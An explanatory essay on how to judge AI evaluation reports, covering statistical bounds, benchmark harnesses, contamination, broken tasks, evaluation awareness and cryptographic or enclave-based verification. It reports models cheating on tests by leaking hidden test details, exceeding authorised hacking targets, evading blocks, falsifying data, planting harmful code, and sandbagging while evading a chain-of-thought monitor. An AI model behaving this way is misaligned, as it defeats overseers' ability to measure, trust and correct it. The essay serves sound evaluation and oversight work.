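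| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 99% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |

Repeated attempts matter most when a failed attempt has few consequences and success is easy to recognise, as when someone tries to break into a copy of a program on their own computer. They matter less if the first failure would alert the victim.

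The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further attempts would probably help mainly with the mixed group. An average success rate of 50% could come from this pattern or from a model that has an even chance on every task, so the record should give results for each task.

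After its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI's announcement for Astra reported that Astra did so in "0% of cases". If there were only 20 cases, the 95% upper bound on Astra's true rate would be 13.9%, but with 1,000 cases it would be 0.3%. Even 20 cases would be convincing evidence of an improvement over Sol, since a model with a 48% rate would have about two chances in a million of staying within its target in all 20, if the cases were independent. The number of cases matters much more to someone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised.

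The same sentence in the announcement says that Sol ran "without production safeguards", but is ambiguous about whether Astra did too. If Astra's safeguards were on, some of the improvement could come from them rather than from the model.

### One model with two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation that runs the benchmark published two main scores for Astra on the day it launched: 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

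ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit in its memory.

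| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two main scores come from different harnesses and different effort levels, but the harness clearly matters more. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, well above its best score with the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 compared with $26,098).

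OpenAI had described the cause five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation was specific enough for others to test, and ARC Prize's own results for Astra fit it well.

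Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure performance under different conditions. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. A customer who builds a product with OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the Provider Adapter score, as long as competing models were also tested with their own developers' features.

When a summary doesn't name the harness, readers can easily compare the wrong numbers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

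The harness may not explain every change in OpenAI's figures. The draft announcement OpenAI gave journalists listed Astra at 98.6% on this benchmark, and the published version listed it at 99.99%. ARC Prize's results include 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have replaced one run with a better one. That would fit its disclaimer about using the maximum score. It would also mean that readers saw the best of six results and could learn about the other five only from ARC Prize's page.

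The scoring rule can also mislead readers. The score measures how efficiently a player uses its moves compared with a human baseline, not the share of games it solves. ARC Prize notes that humans can solve all of the games, so readers may think a score of 62.7% is well below human ability. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Astra's scores come from a different, semi-private set, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 62.7% may be above the average tester's level.

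### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, before GPT-5.6 Sol was generally released, METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

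Sol cheated in more of its runs than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR believes the prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, which is one reason a record needs the full text of both.

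The result depended greatly on how METR scored these runs. It usually counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

None of these methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure could underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours, which rules out the two higher estimates and much of the interval around the lowest. It therefore did not regard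 any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

A summary that gave only the 11.3-hour estimate would have been accurate and followed METR's standard method. It would also have made Sol look unremarkable, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Readers could see the problem only because METR published all three estimates and how it had reached them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

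METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art", that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement is reasonable, but someone who read only the conclusion might assume that it was based on METR's own measurement, which METR had set aside.

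OpenAI gave METR access through an API, which lets outsiders run a model without holding a copy of it. METR could use the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk, and told METR about incidents during internal use of the model.

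METR found those incidents somewhat reassuring. Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught and reported it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR warned that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might have learned to avoid detection. METR said it could not determine this with an ordinary pre-release test, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

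METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its later assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose redactions.

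There is no sign that OpenAI misused its power over the June post, which included plenty of unflattering material. The same terms would matter more for a blander report, because its readers could not tell whether the evaluator had found nothing worrying or had been unable to publish what it found.

### How to check common phrases

In the phrase "no significant uplift", "significant" can mean that the improvement from a model's help is too large to attribute to chance, or that it is large enough to matter. A small study can easily fail to detect an improvement that matters a great deal. If 8 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 5 of 20 complete it without, the difference is 15 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −14 to +44. The result is statistically insignificant, but the model may have more than doubled the novices' chances of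 completing the task.

To check the phrase, a reader needs the number of people in each group, what help the comparison group had, the results for both groups, and the interval. The record should also include the smallest improvement the developer would have considered dangerous and the date it chose that figure. If the developer had chosen 10 points in advance and the whole interval lay below 10, the phrase would be well supported.

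**"Cannot rule out."** After the 20 failures in the hacking example, a developer could truthfully write either that it found no evidence that the model can do the task or that it cannot rule out a 10% success rate. "Cannot rule out" can describe very different situations. The model may have passed nearly every test, the tests may have become too easy to be informative, or the testers may have run out of time. A reader can tell which of these happened if the record includes the exact capability in question, the result that would have ruled it out, and the model's results on each test.

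Anthropic used wording similar to "consistent with our findings" to describe external testing in its card for Claude Opus 5.5. Results can be consistent merely because they are imprecise. METR's two intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5 to 40 hours and 13 to 11,400 hours, overlap even though one central estimate is six times the other. To check a claim of consistency, a reader needs the outside tester's name, its method, its results with their uncertainty, and some idea of what result would have counted as inconsistent.

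The reader also needs to know whether the tester relied on the developer's data. METR based its conclusion about Sol partly on OpenAI's scores, so if OpenAI had cited METR as independent confirmation of those scores, it would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that "the absolute number remains low" for misaligned behaviour, Transformer reports. OpenAI had replayed real coding tasks from its own employees and found that in about 0.25% of them, or one in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A company that gave the model 400 similar tasks would have about a 63% chance of at least one such incident, if the tasks were independent. Because OpenAI published the rate and described what it was counting, readers could decide for themselves whether it was low.

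### When a summary is enough

Few readers want to read 1,000 transcripts. Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who use evaluation results, and all the policy specialists wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical detail. ISED also recommends that the amount of disclosure depend on the system's potential impact and risk, and that public readers, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers receive different levels of detail.

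A summary is often enough when a mistake would be easy to discover and correct. A company choosing a model to sort its customer emails can try several on its own emails for a week, and will learn more from that than from any developer's record. A summary is also often enough when the missing details could not plausibly change the decision. For example, the temperature setting hardly matters if a model scores far above the threshold that requires safeguards and the developer adds them.

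Claims that a model has a dangerous ability generally need less evidence than claims that it lacks one. A single success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, provided the transcript shows that it did not cheat. A claim that the model lacks the ability depends on all the failures, on how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, and on there being no successes among the excluded runs. It therefore needs the fullest record, especially when the developer relies on it to release a model with weaker safeguards.

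When the public cannot see the full record, a trusted body should still be able to inspect it, as with STREAM's attestations. For public readers, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they created and checked the dangerous questions, perhaps with invented examples.

A public summary can also include much more than usual and still be short. For the hacking example, a developer could write: "The released version, with its safeguards off, failed the task in all 20 attempts between 3 and 5 June. We excluded two further runs because the server crashed. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%." This is hardly longer than many existing summaries, and a reader would not conclude from it that the model could never do the task.

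## Whether a test can support the conclusion drawn from it

A developer can report a test in full and still have weak evidence for the conclusion it draws. In the hacking example, a record of the 20 failures would show how the model performed in that test, but not what it could do with better tools or whether it had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

A claim that a model can do something is easier to support, since one verified success is enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra could break into well-protected software. The company's experts gave it a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public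 version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours.

Irregular, a security firm, also tested Astra before release. The model solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This result hardly weakens OpenAI's demonstration, and the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". But if Irregular had been the only tester, readers could easily have concluded that Astra could not carry out such an attack.

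A rule-out claim is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability or tendency because tests did not find it. Its strength depends on the test's detection rate, which is how often the test would detect the capability or tendency in a model that has it.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose experts believe, before any testing, that there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. They use a test that never raises a false alarm and has a detection rate of *s*. If the model passes, the probability that it has the capability anyway is:

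P = 0.3(1 − *s*) / [0.3(1 − *s*) + 0.7]

If 300 of 1,000 such models have the dangerous capability, a test that catches 60% of them finds 180 and misses 120. The other 700 models also pass, so 120 of the 820 models with a clean result, or 14.6%, are dangerous. A test that catches 95% misses only 15, so 15 of the 715 models that pass, or 2.1%, are dangerous.

| Detection rate | Remaining probability if it was 10% before the test | If it was 30% | If it was 70% |
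|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 23.1% | 62.0% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 14.6% | 48.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% |

As models improve, experts should usually assign a higher probability, before testing, that each new one has a dangerous capability. A clean result on the same test is then less reassuring than it was for the previous model.

Developers seldom report a detection rate. They could estimate one by training some models to have a harmless stand-in for the trait, perhaps with further training to hide it, and mixing them with ordinary models. Testers would then try to identify the models with the stand-in without knowing which they were. If they caught 20 out of 20, the 95% lower bound on the detection rate would be 86.1%, by the same calculation as for the 20 failures. A model judged 30% likely to be dangerous before the test could then still have a 5.6% chance of being dangerous after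 a clean result. To show with the same confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%, the testers would have to catch 59 out of 59.

This is expensive, and the calculation assumes that the trained models are independent. Twenty variants of one model may all be detectable in the same way. A trait that developers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

OpenAI used a simpler method with Astra, instructing the model to have the trait instead of training it in. Its researchers told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment measured what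 Astra can do when told to, and is not evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. But it does provide one of the few published detection rates.

### Weak elicitation

The simplest reason for a capable model to fail a test is that the testers didn't give it what it needed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest limit. A developer that stopped at 10 million could have reported the score accurately but still been wrong about what the model was unable to do. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under a given budget, not as the limit of the model's ability.

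Safety training can hide a capability too. One of OpenAI's biological tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold is the experts' score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, well below the threshold, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two. OpenAI used the higher one and treated Astra as having reached the "High" level in biology, where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

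### Questions the model has already seen

Evaluators call a test contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. The audit established that the models had seen some of the material, but it didn't measure how much this had raised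 their scores.

Researchers at Cursor, which makes programming tools, did measure an effect on a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% when it could search the web and the project's history, and 73.0% when it could not, according to a blog post by the company Hyrax (2026). The effect isn't always this large. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers on a web research test in unintended ways, so it blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

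Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so in tests for dangerous capabilities it tends to cause false alarms. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, but used a past flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

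For tests of misbehaviour, the effect is reversed. A model that has been trained on similar scenarios may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere, which makes a clean result misleading. OpenAI reduced this risk by creating two of its tests after Astra's training finished. In one, a second model blocks an unsafe command. Astra never tried to get around the block, while Sol did 5% of the time. The other test used a wider range of barriers, such as error messages denying access. Astra tried to get around them 19% of the time and Sol 64%.

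### Faulty tasks and graders

In the same audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Most often, the tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for details that the task hadn't specified. One problem's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would have failed.

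The 59.4% applies only to the problems that models found hard. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, so it is wrong to say that most of the benchmark was faulty. But a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%. If a developer had set a safety threshold at 90%, a capable model would almost certainly have scored below it unless it had seen the answers.

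OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

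The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete solutions, and in others the model may have found the answer rather than worked it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories. Faults can therefore raise or lower a score, so a reader can't correct for them by adding a few points.

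Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws, even though their questions have definite answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes an update to a set of very difficult problems written and checked by expert mathematicians. Epoch found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 and removed 12. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

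Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The old version was therefore roughly right for comparing models, but it underestimated every model's ability. Rule-out claims usually depend on whether a model is below a fixed level of ability, so faulty tasks can do more damage to them than to rankings.

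### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes good results harder to trust. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo had only three days for testing, and told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

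If a model always mentioned its suspicions, testers could exclude the runs in which it did. OpenAI excluded such runs in another test, which compared how often Astra and Sol misbehaved on coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious incidents than Sol overall, and 57% fewer on tasks where neither model voiced suspicion. This is mildly reassuring, because Astra's advantage did not depend on the runs in which it voiced suspicion.

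Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to notes published as *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Such methods are new, and a sign of awareness doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

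The same difficulty affects tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging and refusals. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this relies on a model revealing in its visible reasoning that it is hiding something. By his account, Anthropic thinks a model might sometimes fail to reveal this but would be unlikely to do so every time. That assumption was reasonable for Sol, which nearly always revealed what it was doing in OpenAI's experiment, but it is much less safe for a model like Astra, which could hide its sandbagging when told to.

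A direct test is to give the model a reason to fail. Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. However, 52% of these samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the versions without the incentive. OpenAI includes both findings in its playbook and argues that readers need the second to avoid overinterpreting the first.

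### Tests that do not resemble real use

OpenAI's claim that Astra went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" comes from a test that paired very difficult hacking problems with an easier target nearby that the model was not supposed to attack. According to the system card, Astra's safeguards were off, so the improvement over Sol came from the model itself.

The UK AI Security Institute then simulated a different scenario, a difficult hacking exercise in which Astra seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions such as trying to insert harmful code into outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might behave better in a real one. The institute warns against relying on this, because models from other companies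 have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

A reader who saw only the first test might have believed that Astra stays within its limits. OpenAI reported the zero rate in its launch announcement without cautioning that a zero rate with two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks. It added that caution six days after release.

The test with coding tasks was meant to be more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work and had each model continue from the same point, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's continuations included 34 serious incidents (0.063%) and Sol's included 73 (0.135%). To check the realism, OpenAI had a model try to pick the original from each pair of real and simulated continuations. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. Astra voiced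 suspicion in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's artificial scenarios.

Even this test covers only the kind of work OpenAI's employees do, and the company warns that the test does not directly measure safety among outside customers. Sol's rate of 0.135% is about half the 0.25% that OpenAI published earlier for the same model, so the figure probably depends a lot on which tasks the researchers use and how they count incidents.

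### OpenAI's criteria applied to its own claim

OpenAI's playbook sets out what evaluators should report for a conclusion to be credible. They should state whether they are estimating what a model can do, comparing models, or testing safeguards, because each needs a different set-up. A comparison should use the same harness for all models, whereas an estimate of dangerous capability should use the strongest harness a skilled user could be expected to have. Evaluators should also describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget and the elicitation, and explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging.

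These are sensible criteria, although OpenAI wrote them for outside evaluators and has an interest in tests that suit its products. The playbook doesn't try to settle how to test for misaligned behaviour, so it offers little help with claims like Astra's 0%. It does apply to claims about capability, such as OpenAI's conclusion that Astra does not need to be treated as "Critical" in biology. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI based its conclusion on four tests of biological prediction:

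| Test | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI meets several of its own criteria. It describes the tasks in detail, and for three tests it used unpublished laboratory data, which makes contamination unlikely. On the same three, it tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse. It acknowledges that the results are a lower bound on capability and that other prompts, longer runs or further training could raise them. But its descriptions of the tests don't include the token budget, so readers can't judge whether more tokens would have raised the scores, as they did in the UK institute's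 hacking test.

The thresholds are a bigger weakness. OpenAI set those for its laboratory knowledge tests by measuring how well human experts performed. For the newer tests, it relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the thresholds preliminary and difficult to set. We don't know whether a model that could really help design a new pathogen would score above 0.60 or 0.75 on these tasks. If such a model would score 0.50, the tests' detection rate is close to zero.

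The tests also cover only one obstacle. OpenAI's planning for the Critical level includes creative ideas, biological design, laboratory work, operational help and automation. If every dangerous route depends on the model for the design work, a model that can't do it can be ruled out as Critical. But an expert might supply the design and need the model's help with something else.

Astra may well be below the Critical level, and the scores are some evidence for this, especially as two of them are almost the same as Sol's. However, the nonprofit SecureBio found that versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to generate designable proteins within the limits of its design task. OpenAI's results support the narrower claim that Astra fell short of provisional thresholds on four prediction tasks. Concluding from this that Astra is below the Critical level depends mostly on expert judgement.

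### When imperfect tests are still useful

Developers can reply that no test is perfect and that they combine tests with other evidence, which is a good reply if the different kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. In the example with a 30% starting probability, one clean result from a test with a 60% detection rate leaves a 14.6% chance of danger. A clean result from a second, independent test with the same detection rate would reduce this to 6.4%. But if both tests miss the same models, for instance because those models recognise both as tests, the probability remains 14.6%.

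Evidence from outside the tests is therefore especially valuable. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking evaluations had increased its uncertainty. The disclosed incidents revealed behaviour that a developer might not have thought to test for.

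Comparison with an earlier model can also help. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and had no new worrying traits. This saves the developer from proving everything again, and faulty tasks do less harm to comparisons. But any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the new one.

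A weak test matters least when the developer responds to doubt with caution, because the results do not have to settle the question for the decision to be sound. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, and tightened its controls before it had proof. Less than a month later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

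## Technical proof that an evaluation was run as stated

Even a good test provides little evidence if the developer's account of it is false. A developer could test a different model from the one it names, alter a score, or set the pass mark after seeing the results, and readers of its system card would probably not notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates developers' unverified results as giving "very little confidence" on their own.

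A regulator could check whether an evaluation was run as stated by repeating it on a copy of the model. But developers keep their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, secret, and evaluators do the same with their questions. Four technical methods let outsiders check parts of the developer's account without obtaining the weights, and some also protect the questions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom or what one must still trust |
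|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The test plan and the weights | Short fingerprints, published before the run | The developer, for everything about the run itself |
| Signed log | A fingerprint and date for each record | A list that nobody can quietly change or backdate | The developer, for the truth of each entry; the log's keeper, for the dates |
| Secure hardware | The weights, the questions and the test code | A score and a signed statement of what ran | The chip maker, the cloud provider, and the writers of any code nobody inspected |
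| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, kept secret, and the questions | A score and a mathematical proof | The cryptography, and the software that turns the model into equations |

### Hashes and signed logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its test plan before a run and reveal the plan afterwards. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the developer hasn't changed the plan.

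*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two properties such a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that the developer can't later present a different file, and hiding, so that the published string reveals nothing about the file's contents. A plain hash of a short plan may not be hiding. If readers know everything in the plan except a whole-number pass mark from 1% to 100%, they can hash all 100 versions and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the plan before hashing it, and revealing both later.

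A developer can hash its weights in the same way without revealing them. The hash commits the developer to one file, but doesn't show that the developer used that file in the test.

To protect the whole evaluation record, the developer signs each log entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If each entry also includes the hash of the one before, changing or deleting an old entry breaks every later link in the chain. An outside body should hold a copy of the log and date the entries, because a developer with the only copy could rewrite the whole chain.

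Both methods cost almost nothing and would resolve some doubts about changed scores and thresholds set late. But a developer can just as easily sign a false record, so the log proves only that the record hasn't changed since it was logged.

### A test inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.

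Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a protocol on this for a developer, an evaluator and a regulator who don't fully trust one another:

1. The evaluator and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip attests to the software and the key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its weights, and the evaluator encrypts the code and questions, so that only the enclave can open them.
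4. The enclave runs the test in an inner sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the result, and releases a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking that score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes of the code and questions with those it agreed to.

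The regulator learns that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on the approved test. It does this without seeing the model's weights, and the test questions stay hidden from the developer.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Part of the extra cost came from having to use a general-purpose processor. The same compressed model cost $2.61 on that processor without an enclave, and the enclave roughly doubled that. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support enclaves.

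Google has since tried the approach on such a GPU. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a test of Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues believe this is the first time anyone has protected both a frontier-class company's weights and another organisation's closed benchmark in this way. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

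The pilot shows that a frontier developer can do this, but the evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. In the full design, each party may hide code that uses only approved operations, which can't send data out of the enclave. In the pilot, Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary components that the team couldn't replace in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator worried about Google keeping the questions therefore had to rely partly on Google's word. This is still much better than sending the questions through an ordinary API, where the developer receives them as plain text.

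Trask and colleagues publish no scores or measured running time. Their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the GPU. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one GPU, but the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues still have to connect many enclaves securely. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

Enclaves can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them, including ones that infer secrets from a chip's outward behaviour. Running the same test on hardware from different manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but would also give thieves more places to steal the weights.

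### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, which here is the model's weights. The developer rewrites the model's calculations as a very large set of equations and proves that the weights it has committed to satisfy them for a given question and answer. Checking the proof does not require trusting a chip maker.

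South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to whole benchmarks. The developer runs the test normally, generates a proof for each answer, and publishes the proofs with the hash of the weights. It can also combine the proofs into one that reveals the score but not the individual answers. Checking a proof took under three seconds, but making one for a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, per token. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine.

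Costs have fallen quickly since then:

| System | Model size (parameters) | Proving time | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
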